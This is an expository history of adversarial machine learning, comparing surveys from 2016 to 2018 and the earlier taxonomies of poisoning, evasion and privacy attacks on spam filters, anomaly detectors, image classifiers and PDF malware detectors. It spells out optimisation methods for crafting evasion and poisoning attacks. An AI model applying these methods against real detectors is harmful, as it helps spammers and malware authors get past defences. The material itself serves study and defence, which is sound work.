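# How surveys of 2016–2018 reorganized adversarial machine learning

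## The attack taxonomy the surveys inherited, 2006–2014

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It grew out of computer security, where spam filters, virus detectors and network monitors had begun to learn their rules from examples. The people whose messages and programs these systems blocked had a strong motive to supply misleading examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's history, dates its first studies to 2004. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a scheme that sorts attacks along three axes. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, and then a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy, extended it over the next eight years. The scheme and its extensions form the field's older taxonomy.

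At the end of 2013, researchers found that almost invisible changes to an image could make deep neural networks misclassify it, and a much larger literature followed. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups wrote surveys to organize the new work. These surveys can be compared by the axes they favoured and by how they treated the older categories, including whether they ignored them.

### The basic terms, on a spam filter

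A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". During training, a learning algorithm chooses the function using a collection of emails that are already labeled. The filter then labels new emails, and researchers call this stage test time, even when the filter is in daily use. The algorithm works on features of each email, which in the simplest case are a list of ones and zeros recording which words occur.

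Such a filter can err by letting spam into the inbox (a false negative) or by blocking legitimate mail (a false positive).

A spammer can attack a learned filter during training or once it is in use. Poisoning puts misleading messages into the training data so that the algorithm picks a bad function. Evasion changes the spam and leaves the function alone. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and reposted in 2017) describes it as manipulating samples to get past a system already in use. Both attacks exploit the assumption, made by most learning methods, that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. An adversary who controls some of either can make that assumption false, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats this as the central problem.

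A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The 2010 paper defines it more briefly as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities", and includes knowledge under capabilities. It assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, on the grounds that overestimating the attacker is better than underestimating them.

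### Three axes in three wordings

The Berkeley researchers and their collaborators set out the axes three times, with different wording each time. Their running example was network intrusion detection in 2006 and spam in 2010. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which expanded an invited talk, presented the third version.

| Axis | Category | 2006 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
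| Influence | Causative | Alters training through influence over the training data | Influences learning through control over training data | As in 2006 |
| Influence | Exploratory | Leaves training alone; uses probing, offline analysis or the like to discover information | Exploits misclassifications without affecting training | Leaves training alone; uses probing or the like to discover information about the detector or its training data |
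| Security violation | Integrity | Intrusions pass as normal (false negatives) | Compromises assets through false negatives | As in 2006 |
| Security violation | Availability | So many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable | Denial of service, usually through false positives | As in 2006 in the list of definitions, as in 2010 in the explanation below it |
| Security violation | Privacy | No such category | No such category | The attacker obtains information from the learner, at the expense of users' secrecy or privacy |
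| Specificity | Targeted | One point or a small set of points | A particular instance | As in 2006 |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | A very general class of points, such as any false negative | A wide class of instances | As in 2006 |

"Exploratory" is the least settled of these terms. Under the 2006 definition, an exploratory attacker seeks information, yet the same paper's exploratory integrity attack consists of finding an intrusion that the detector misses, which is evasion. The word therefore covered both learning about a filter and evading it. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues kept misclassification in the definition and called querying a classifier "probing", but the information-seeking definition returned a year later. Plainer terms were also coming into use. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* already uses "poisoning" alongside the older pair, and by 2017 Biggio and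 Roli could report that "poisoning" and "evasion" were the more common terms.

The definition of availability attacks also changed. In 2006 they were a broader class than integrity attacks because they included both kinds of error. The 2010 version is tidier, assigning false negatives to integrity and mostly false positives to availability, but an attack that ruins a filter by causing both fits neither class neatly. Specificity hardly changed, and the authors described it each time as a spectrum from "targeted" to "indiscriminate".

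In the 2010 paper the axes do more than label. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$. In the exploratory game the attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the data that the classifier will face. Training data $X$ arrive, the defender computes the classifier $f = H(X)$, the attacker's procedure yields a set $E$ of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, and the players add up the cost:

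$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training data, and so affects $f$ itself. Influence therefore determines which moves the attacker can make. Security violation determines which errors the cost $C$ penalizes heavily for the defender, and specificity determines whether those penalties fall on a few inputs or many. The Cagliari group later built on this division, in which one axis describes what the attacker can do and two describe what the attacker wants.

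### One filter, four attacks

Each axis was meant to be independent of the others, which gives eight classes of attack. "The Security of Machine Learning" (2010) illustrates all eight with attacks on a spam filter, but these are only four distinct attacks, each in a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer planning a campaign to sell watches first sends harmless messages made of the same words. One published example recasts "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only single words cannot tell these apart, so once it has retrained on the harmless version, the sales pitch gets through. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs to deliver one particular message, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. It fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign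 starts, and it is harder to carry out with a word like "Viagra", which the filter already associates strongly with spam.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The attacker may hope that the user gives up and switches the filter off, or he may be a merchant who wants a competitor to miss orders. The attack is targeted if it is meant to block one expected email, and indiscriminate if it is meant to block legitimate mail in general.

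In an exploratory integrity attack, a spammer might, for example, misspell telltale words or swap them for synonyms until the message passes the filter. In the targeted version, he has a particular message to get through. In the indiscriminate version, he tries many messages and sends whichever works.

The remaining category, exploratory availability, fits the grid poorly. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, so that bounces, holiday notices and angry replies bury the victim's inbox. But those replies are not spam, so a filter that lets them in has classified them correctly, and the classifier has not been attacked. Barreno and colleagues concede that attacks of this class on learning components are uncommon, and suspect that someone who wants to deny service, and has no control over training, has better options.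 "Targeted" also changes meaning in this category. The flood hits the whole inbox, so the target can only be a person, not a particular message. The same change occurs in the 2006 grid, where a targeted availability attack makes the system unusable "for one person or service". Specificity therefore covered both particular inputs and particular victims from the start, and nobody separated the two.

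The grid proved useful elsewhere, and the best evidence is the group's own attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam, combines the scores as if words occurred independently, and sorts messages into spam, legitimate and unsure. The researchers carried out both versions of the causative availability attack. In the indiscriminate version, the dictionary attack, each attack message contains an enormous list of words. They trained the filter on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack messages making up 1% of the training data. Without an attack, the filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail as legitimate. Using the word list of Aspell, a spelling checker, reduced that to 66%, and using 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings, reduced it to 47%. An ideal attack with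 every possible word reduced it to 4.6%, but that figure is a bound, since nobody can send such a message. In the targeted version, the focused attack, the spammer guesses words from one legitimate email that he wants the filter to block.

The group then tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each candidate training message, compares the two versions on a quiz set of other emails, and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy too much. It rejected every dictionary attack message. Against focused attacks, it caught 7% of the attack messages when the spammer had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and only 25% when he had guessed them all, probably because damage to one future email barely affects accuracy on the quiz set. The defence worked far better against one attack than the other, although the two have the same influence and security violation and differ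 only in specificity.

### What the 2011 paper added

Privacy was the visible addition, though the earlier papers had come close to it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues remarked that an adversary who knew a classifier's decision boundary, the line between what it accepts and rejects, might be able to infer confidential facts about the training data. The 2010 paper listed leakage as a research direction and noted that a spam filter's handling of certain words may reveal what its user's mail is about or who sends it. Huang and colleagues made privacy a third type of security violation, stated that the 2006 scheme had not captured it, and gave it a separate section because they found it different in kind.

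The 2010 version of the taxonomy defines integrity and availability attacks by the errors the attacker wants. Privacy attacks differ because they don't require an error. A spam filter can leak the contents of its training mail while labelling every message correctly. Privacy attacks can still be classified by influence, according to whether the attacker probes a finished model for facts about its training data or plants training examples that make the system reveal facts about the others. Huang and colleagues discuss differential privacy as a remedy, a mathematical guarantee that what a system releases depends very little on any single record.

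The same paper also discusses limits on the attacker at length, and these mattered at least as much for later work. Huang and colleagues say the taxonomy only partly describes the attacker's motives and capabilities, so they cover the rest separately, including how the attacker can change the data. In their insertion model, the attacker completely controls a small number of data points, like a spammer who can write any email but send only so many. In the alteration model, he can change every data point but only by a limited amount, as when he adds traffic to a network whose other users he cannot control. The application also limits the attacker. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick users into marking spam as legitimate and easier to trick them into marking a strange message as spam, so they attacked the availability of SpamBayes rather than its integrity.

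The other heading is knowledge, which covers the learning algorithm, the features and the data. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Its evidence that knowledge of the features and data also matters comes partly from a second case study, on a detector of unusual traffic volumes in a backbone network. The study compared attackers who knew nothing about current traffic, attackers who could watch only the link where they injected their own, and attackers who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The attacker who could watch one link added enough traffic to raise average link volumes by 10%, which increased the share of his later attacks that went undetected from under 4% to 28%. None of the taxonomy's three axes covers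 the attacker's knowledge.

### From a class of attack to a computed attack

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) reorganized these categories in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a 2014 journal article that they reposted three years later. They describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal includes security violation and specificity. Capability has four parts: influence, how far the attack shifts the proportions of the classes, how many and which samples the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much. Knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives to queries.

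All three older axes survive in this arrangement, but they now help define the attack as an optimisation problem. A designer cannot judge how bad an attack will be from a label such as "indiscriminate exploratory integrity attack". For Biggio and colleagues, the attacker's goal is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and knowledge and capability fix what the attacker can use and change. If the attacker is assumed to be rational, the best attack is the solution to this problem, and the designer can run it against the system before anyone else does. The 2014 framework was a general method for finding such attacks, whereas in 2006 Barreno and colleagues had worked out the best attack for a single case. They studied how to poison a very simple anomaly detector, which accepts anything inside a sphere around the average of its training data. If $N$ points support the sphere at the outset, moving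 it by $D$ times its own radius takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ attack points.

Their spam example shows the steps. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in an email and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight that the filter gives the word, positive if it points towards spam. The filter computes $g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + w_0$ and accepts the email as legitimate if the result is below zero. The attacker's goal is to get as much spam accepted as possible. He knows the features, the weights and the threshold. He cannot touch the training data, but in each spam email he may insert or disguise up to $n_{\max}$ words. For an email $x$, the best altered version $x'$ is the solution of

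$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n_{\max}$$

The attacker can do this in a single pass through the words, in decreasing order of absolute weight. The attacker inserts each missing word that counts towards legitimate mail, disguises each word present that counts towards spam, and stops after $n_{\max}$ changes.

Biggio and colleagues trained two kinds of linear classifier, each with four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails and attacked them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so an ordinary evaluation would have given no reason to prefer one. All the spam got through once 30 to 50 words per message had been changed, depending on the filter. The filters failed at different rates, and a logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary held up clearly better than the rest. This is a worst case, in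 which the attacker knows everything relevant. It is also slightly artificial, because the researchers changed the lists of ones and zeros that represented the emails, not the emails themselves, and counted adding a harmless word the same as mangling the product's name, which a spammer would presumably mind much more.

Two more examples apply the procedure to a login system that checks face and fingerprint, and to the poisoning of an intrusion detector. Of the two detector settings, the one that performed slightly better without an attack performed worse once about 1% of the training data was malicious. All three examples are integrity attacks. The definition of the attacker's goal also includes availability and privacy, but the article contains no worked attack on either. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reused the framework.

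### The finding that set off the new literature

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks for image recognition misclassify some altered images that look unchanged to a person. They called these images adversarial examples. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a label $l$ of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by its length $\|r\|_2$, for which the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and all pixels stay in range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method, and they found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. In one set of images, all of which the network had recognised correctly, it classified every altered version as an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled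 networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers later disputed whether any of this was new in principle, but it clearly drew attention to the field. Biggio and Roli date the surge to 2014 and counted more than 150 preprints on the subject in the two years before their review. The older taxonomy had no category for the attacker's choice of label. A filter that sorts email into "spam" and "legitimate" can give only one wrong answer for any email, and Barreno and colleagues had limited themselves to two classes and left larger numbers for later work.

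## The surveys of 2016–2018 and what each set out to cover

By October 2018 the field had at least eight surveys that covered the new work on deep networks. Security researchers wrote some of them, and researchers in computer vision and the older field of pattern recognition wrote others. Three appeared between early December 2017 and early January 2018, too close together for their authors to have built on one another's first versions. The surveys also define the subject to include different attacks, so a category missing from one may have been left out deliberately.

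### A common vocabulary for the whole system

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman wrote *SoK*, posted as a preprint in November 2016, to give the field a shared language. They complained that researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation were each working on part of the problem, with no common terms. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that computer-security conferences use for papers that organize existing research. Papernot and McDaniel were at Pennsylvania State University, and Sinha and Wellman were at the University of Michigan.

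They also thought that earlier threat models had covered learning algorithms in isolation. Theirs covers the full path of data through a system. A sensor records something in the physical world, software turns the recording into features, the model computes an output, and another component acts on it. In one of their examples, a car photographs a traffic sign and brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. The survey then describes attacks on training, attacks on trained models, and defences. The chapter on defences is unusually broad and also includes privacy guarantees, fairness and ways of explaining a model's decisions.

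In the preprint, Papernot and colleagues explicitly leave out the effects of AI on safety in society, for which they refer readers to a review by Amodei and colleagues, and trusted computing platforms, which use special hardware to protect a computation. They also leave out the theft of data or models during training, which they regard as an ordinary access-control problem because what a thief can take depends on who can get into the computers, not on whether the computers are learning. They concentrate on classification for brevity and discuss representative papers because they could not cite everything.

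### Attacks as a change of distribution

What most distinguishes the 2016 preprint from the other surveys is its use of PAC theory, a mathematical account of what a learner can guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In this theory, inputs $x$ and their true labels $y$ come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution $D$. The learner chooses a rule $h$ from some class of rules $\mathcal{H}$, such as all straight-line boundaries, and a loss $l_h(x,y)$ measures how wrong the rule is on one example. The learner would like to minimize the risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution:

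$$r(h) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,l_h(x,y)\,]$$

Since $D$ is unknown, the learner minimizes the average loss on its training examples instead and obtains a rule $\hat h$. Let $h^*$ be the best rule in the class. The PAC guarantee is then

$$P\big(|r(h^*) - r(\hat h)| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The learned rule is very probably almost as good as the best one available. This holds if there are enough examples for the training loss to be a fair estimate of the risk for every rule in the class at once, and if the algorithm finds a rule whose training loss is close to the minimum.

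Papernot and colleagues draw two lessons from this, one of which restates in PAC terms the older taxonomy's point about broken assumptions. Poisoning changes $D$ for the training data, and evasion changes it for the data given to the trained model.

The other lesson is that a rule can be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur and still have a very low risk, because risk is an average that gives rare inputs little weight. In the extreme case, a classifier scores 100% on test data while making many errors in regions where the distribution puts no probability. An attacker can send inputs from those regions even though ordinary users never do. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of security, which is perhaps the most useful point the survey takes from the theory.

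The theory also includes a limit on poisoning, which Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993. A learner can keep its error down to $\epsilon$ only if the attacker controls at most a fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training data. For 90% accuracy, that limit is one example in eleven.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

The preprint ends with two theorems of its own. Papernot and colleagues assume that data are plentiful, so that the learned rule is in effect $h^*$. An attacker is present with probability $q$, and when he is, he replaces $D$ with another distribution $\dot D$. They call his attack $\alpha$-effective if even the rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that suits $\dot D$ best has a higher loss there than $h^*$ has on ordinary data, by an amount $\alpha$:

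$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} E_{\dot D}\,[\,l_h\,] = E_D\,[\,l_{h^*}] + \alpha$$

The "no free lunch" theorem states that against such an attack, every rule in the class has an expected loss of at least

$$E_D\,[\,l_{h^*}] + q\alpha$$

Choosing at random among several rules does not help. When no attacker is present, no rule in the class does better than $h^*$. When one is present, no rule does better than the loss of $h^*$ plus $\alpha$. Weighting the two cases by $1-q$ and $q$ shows that the average loss is at least the loss of $h^*$ plus $q\alpha$. If the best rule errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, the attack adds 20 percentage points of error, and the attacker is present half the time, then no rule in the class can have an average error below 15%.

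An $\alpha$-effective attack must defeat every rule in the class, including one chosen with the attack in mind. An attack that fools only the rule in use does not qualify, since the defender might repair the damage by collecting more data or retraining on the altered examples. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist, given the resources they require. To make their existence plausible, the paper shows a set of points that a straight line separates well except in one sparse corner, where the true boundary winds. An attacker who picks inputs only from that corner can defeat any straight line.

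This suggests using a more flexible class of rules, which the other theorem covers. Suppose a richer class $\mathcal{H}'$ contains $\mathcal{H}$, and the best rule in $\mathcal{H}'$ has a loss lower by $\beta$ than the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$. Against an attack designed for $\mathcal{H}$, some rule in $\mathcal{H}'$ then has an expected loss of at most $E_D[l_{h^*}] + q\alpha - \beta$. The benefit disappears if the attacker designs the attack for $\mathcal{H}'$, because the first theorem then applies to that class too.

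The proof of this second theorem seems to have a gap. It applies the improvement $\beta$ on ordinary data to the rule in $\mathcal{H}'$ that does best on the attacker's data, but the definition guarantees that improvement only for the rule that does best on ordinary data. The step is sound if the same rule does best on both, for example if the richer class contains a rule that labels every input correctly.

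Papernot and colleagues argue that the theorem does not force a classifier to give up accuracy to become robust, because a classifier that is right on every input cannot be fooled. In their view, the trade-off appears only when data are limited. Richer model classes need more examples, and without them the learner overfits, picking up accidents of its training set. Both theorems assume plentiful data, so this part of the argument rests on general experience with overfitting and not on the proofs.

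### What changed in the 2018 version

Papernot and colleagues published the final version in 2018 at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. They made several cuts to the preprint without explaining them. They dropped the opening words of its title, "Towards the Science of", and removed the chapter on PAC theory, the theorems and their proofs, and a passage that treated attack and defence as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the attacker then adapts to it.

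The 2018 version keeps the underlying idea in a much weaker form. It says that the complexity of learned models makes them hard to defend, yet robust models seem to need that complexity, which "may indicate a fundamental disadvantage for the defender". It also keeps the bound on poisoning but drops the surrounding theory. The 2016 version used PAC theory as one of its tools, while the 2018 abstract describes a theoretical understanding of that sort as something the field has yet to construct.

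Some of the practical advice also changed. The authors summarize their findings in numbered take-away messages, ten in the preprint and eight in the final version. In 2016 they advised anyone using adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, to include examples from all known attacks. By 2018 they thought that no set of examples could cover every input a model might receive, and that future defences would almost certainly need models that are less certain about unfamiliar inputs. They also dropped a warning that attackers without access to a model find it harder to force a particular wrong label. Other researchers had meanwhile found that an attack that fools several substitute models at once is more likely to make the target model produce the attacker's chosen label.

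The main addition is a trust model, which names four groups of people around a deployed system:

- Data owners own or look after the data and the environment in which the system runs. The example is an organization that uses face recognition for its logins.
- System providers build the system and its algorithms, like the vendor of the login software.
- Consumers use the service, like the organization's staff.
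- Outsiders have some access to the system or can influence its inputs.

To build a trust model, an analyst decides whether each party involved in a system is trusted, untrusted or trusted only for certain actions. Papernot and colleagues recommend no particular trust model and use the idea mainly to explain where an attacker's powers come from. For example, an attacker may know a model's internals because someone in the data pipeline leaked them, and may alter the learning algorithm by colluding with whoever runs the training.

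The trust model also separates model confidentiality from data confidentiality, which the preprint had treated almost as one goal. A company that does not trust its customers will want to keep its model confidential, while customers who do not trust the company will want to keep their data from it and may also want protection from one another. This clarifies the goals, but the survey does not use the trust model to classify attacks. Its overview table of attacks on trained models still arranges them by the attacker's knowledge, access and goal, much as in 2016.

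The final version also excludes the security of the environment around a model. Securing the model does not solve that larger problem, which Papernot and colleagues leave to future work. They also leave out privacy measures that add randomness to the data before it reaches the model. The survey covers fairness and accountability only where they touch on security and privacy, and the authors say a full treatment would need an SoK of its own.

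### A review from the older field

Biggio and Roli posted *Wild Patterns* in December 2017, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published it in 2018. They belonged to the Cagliari group that had extended the older taxonomy, and they wanted to connect research like the group's on spam and malware with the new work on images. They also wanted to correct what they saw as misconceptions about how to test a system's security and when the field began.

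The chapters follow the order in which an engineer might secure a system before releasing it. The opening chapter describes security as an arms race and argues for anticipating attacks. Three "golden rules" follow: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. Under these headings Biggio and Roli describe the attacker, simulate attacks and discuss defences. Each rule has a motto, two attributed to Sun Tzu and one from the boxing film *Million Dollar Baby*. The review also reports experiments from Biggio and Roli's own research, including an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognize 28 household objects.

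The framework covers only supervised learning, which uses labelled training examples. Biggio and Roli refer readers to other papers for attacks on feature selection and on clustering, which groups unlabelled data. Their overview includes privacy attacks, though they say the coverage is not thorough. They treat only evasion and poisoning in detail, because these best fit the optimization method of the group's 2014 framework.

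### The surveys centred on deep networks

*Adversarial Examples*, by Yuan, He and colleagues at the University of Florida, covered much less ground in more detail. They posted the survey in December 2017, and it appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2019. They set out to review the methods for generating adversarial examples and sort them into a taxonomy. They describe fifteen methods or families of methods, then attacks on tasks other than image classification, then countermeasures and open problems.

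They state their limits in the threat model itself:

- The attacker acts only after training and can alter only the inputs. He may know the model but cannot change it or its training data.
- The target is a deep neural network. The authors chose these networks because they perform so well.
- The attacker wants to compromise integrity, which here means making the model perform worse.

Yuan and colleagues call poisoning "another interesting topic" and cite half a dozen papers on it, but omit it for lack of space. They acknowledge attacks on confidentiality and privacy but concentrate on attacks that degrade performance. They consider only papers published before November 2017 and deal mainly with images.

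These limits leave little of the older taxonomy to work with, because if every attack comes after training and aims at integrity, influence and security violation are the same for all of them. The attacks then differ largely in how the attacker computes the change to an image. The survey does not keep strictly to its limits, however, since its applications include an attack on a malware detector built from decision trees rather than a neural network.

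Akhtar and Mian (2018), of the University of Western Australia, wrote *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* for a wider readership. They posted the survey in January 2018 and published it in *IEEE Access* the same year. They describe it as the first comprehensive survey of its subject, but this is true at most for computer vision alone, since Yuan and colleagues had posted their survey a couple of weeks earlier and also dealt mostly with images.

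Akhtar and Mian begin with a glossary of fifteen terms and then describe the attacks, mainly in chronological order, without a taxonomy chapter. "Threat model" is just one entry in the glossary, where it means the types of attack that a given method considers. Separate chapters cover attacks under real-world conditions, explanations of why adversarial examples exist, and defences, followed by a broader outlook. Akhtar and Mian classify attacks as laboratory or real-world according to how the original researchers tested them, but warn that almost any of the laboratory attacks could matter in practice.

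The survey covers small changes to the inputs of a trained model, so it excludes poisoning, and its glossary has no entry for the term. It gives technical details for popular and representative methods and refers readers to the original papers for the rest.

Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues posted *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* in September 2018, and a journal version followed in 2021. Its stated purpose is to discuss attacks under various threat models, along with the strengths and weaknesses of recent countermeasures. Deep learning is the focus of the introduction and many of the examples, but the survey returned to a broader scope, closer to that of the SoK. It covers evasion, poisoning, and attacks that extract a model or information about its training data.

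The remaining three surveys are shorter or more specialized. Kumar and Mehta's *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) gave an early overview of attacks in every phase of machine learning, from data collection to daily operation. *A Survey on Security Threats and Defensive Techniques of Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Li and colleagues, took what its subtitle calls a "data driven view". It divided threats between training and testing, covered older algorithms as well as deep networks, and included data security and privacy among the defences. Serban and Poll's *Adversarial Examples* (2018) covered only that phenomenon but in more depth, including why such examples exist, why they transfer between models and what they mean for safety.

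### Who built on whom

Most of these schemes derive from the Berkeley papers in one of two ways. Biggio and Roli present their framework as an extension of the Berkeley taxonomy, developed through their own group's work up to and after 2014. They cite several of Papernot's research papers but not the SoK, although it had been public for a year.

The Berkeley taxonomy also reached Yuan and colleagues through the SoK. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues based the SoK's threat model on the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues and on *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, an earlier paper by Papernot, McDaniel and others. In 2018 they added the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues to these sources. Yuan and colleagues say that the SoK inspired their threat model. They must have used the preprint, because they mention the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarize as a trade-off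 between accuracy and robustness, leaving out the condition about limited data. They also drew on the Berkeley taxonomy directly, since they describe its three axes and adopt them for deep learning.

Chakraborty and colleagues borrowed the most. Like the SoK, their survey describes the attack surface as a four-step pipeline and illustrates it with an automated vehicle. It also divides the attacker's capabilities between training and testing, and lists the same ways of corrupting a model during training: adding data, modifying data and tampering with the learning algorithm. It takes its categories of attacker goals from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* instead. The agreement between the survey and the SoK is therefore poor evidence that two groups reached the same scheme independently.

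| Survey | First version | Learning systems covered | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | November 2016 | Machine learning in general, mainly classifiers | Poisoning, evasion, and theft of models or data through a trained model |
| Kumar and Mehta | July 2017 | Machine learning in general | Attacks in all phases |
| Biggio and Roli | December 2017 | Supervised learning, including deep networks | Evasion and poisoning in detail, privacy in outline |
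| Yuan and colleagues | December 2017 | Deep networks, mainly for images | Evasion |
| Akhtar and Mian | January 2018 | Deep networks in computer vision | Evasion |
| Liu and colleagues | 2018 | Machine learning in general | Attacks during training and testing |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | September 2018 | Machine learning, with an emphasis on deep networks | Poisoning, evasion, and extraction of models or data |
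| Serban and Poll | October 2018 | Machine learning in general | Evasion by adversarial examples |

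## Whether adversarial examples were a new kind of attack

Many researchers came to the subject through the altered images that Szegedy and colleagues published at a conference in 2014, and assumed the field began that year. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli call this the field's main misconception. They argue that the field began in 2004, that adversarial examples are evasion attacks under a newer name, and that work on deep networks has rediscovered earlier results. They cite eleven papers that imply the later date; Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote five of them. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the answer, since both helped write a 2013 paper that, by their account, anticipated much of the later work.

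### Spam filters in 2004 and 2005

Their history starts with *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues summarize it as a game in which an adversary and a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature separately, both take costs into account. Biggio and Roli emphasize that spam got past linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, after a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed defending the filter by repeatedly simulating the attack and retraining on the results. Biggio and Roli find this not very different from adversarial training, which Szegedy and colleagues suggested for deep networks about ten years later.

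In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek considered a spammer who can only send messages to the filter and watch what happens to them. As Papernot and colleagues summarize the paper, the spammer looks for the cheapest altered version $x'$ of a message $x$ that the filter $f$ accepts:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{legitimate}$$

The weight $a_i$ measures how much the spammer minds changing feature $i$. Lowd and Meek asked whether the spammer can solve this problem with a polynomial number of queries, which stays manageable as the problem grows. According to Papernot and colleagues, the spammer can do so when features are continuous, but discrete features, such as whether a word occurs, make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The spammer does not have to solve the separate problem of reconstructing the whole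 filter.

Biggio and Roli also point to signs of an established research community, including a 2007 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS, a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a yearly workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. The 2004 date is the best-supported part of their argument and, if anything, is too late. They mention earlier work on fake fingerprints that fooled biometric systems, and Kearns and Li had proved their limit on poisoning in 1993.

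### The PDF detector that seemed safe

The early attacks worked on linear classifiers, and around 2010 the idea spread that nonlinear ones might be harder to evade. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm this. Its detector learns to recognize malicious PDF files from how the objects inside a file are arranged. Šrndić and Laskov tested it on about 600,000 real files and then tried to evade it.

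One version of the detector was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It used an RBF kernel, a way of comparing inputs that allows the boundary to curve. In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, Šrndić and Laskov report that the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They found this surprising and had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the kernel transforms the features in a way that an attacker would find hard to invert.

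Biggio and Roli reject the inference because they think the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. A classifier that withstands a poorly suited attack may still fail against a better one. An attacker also does not need to invert the transformation, only to know the gradient of the classifier's score, which is how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes.

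Later in 2013, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio and colleagues turned this into an attack, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Let $g(x)$ be the score, positive for files that the classifier considers malicious, and let $x^0$ be the original file. The attacker solves

$$\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. The procedure takes a small step in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest, moves the result back within the limit if it has gone too far, and repeats until the score stops improving. For a linear classifier the best direction is the same everywhere. With PDF files this usually meant adding the keyword "/Linearized" until its count reached the maximum and then moving on to the next most useful keyword.

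Nonlinear classifiers are more awkward. The descent can stall where the score is flat, or end up in a region with almost no training data, where the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second objective, which they call mimicry:

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ files that the classifier considers legitimate. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to one of them, and $h$ sets how close it must be. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the attack more strongly towards files that look legitimate.

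They tested this on SVMs and small neural networks, each trained on 500 PDF files using counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing objects can corrupt a file. When the classifiers were set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, five to ten additions were enough for almost every malicious file to evade the linear SVM. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and the neural networks were harder still. Biggio and colleagues explain that the networks' scores were so flat around most files that gradient descent had no slope to follow. With mimicry, the attack succeeded clearly more often against both the RBF SVM and the neural networks.

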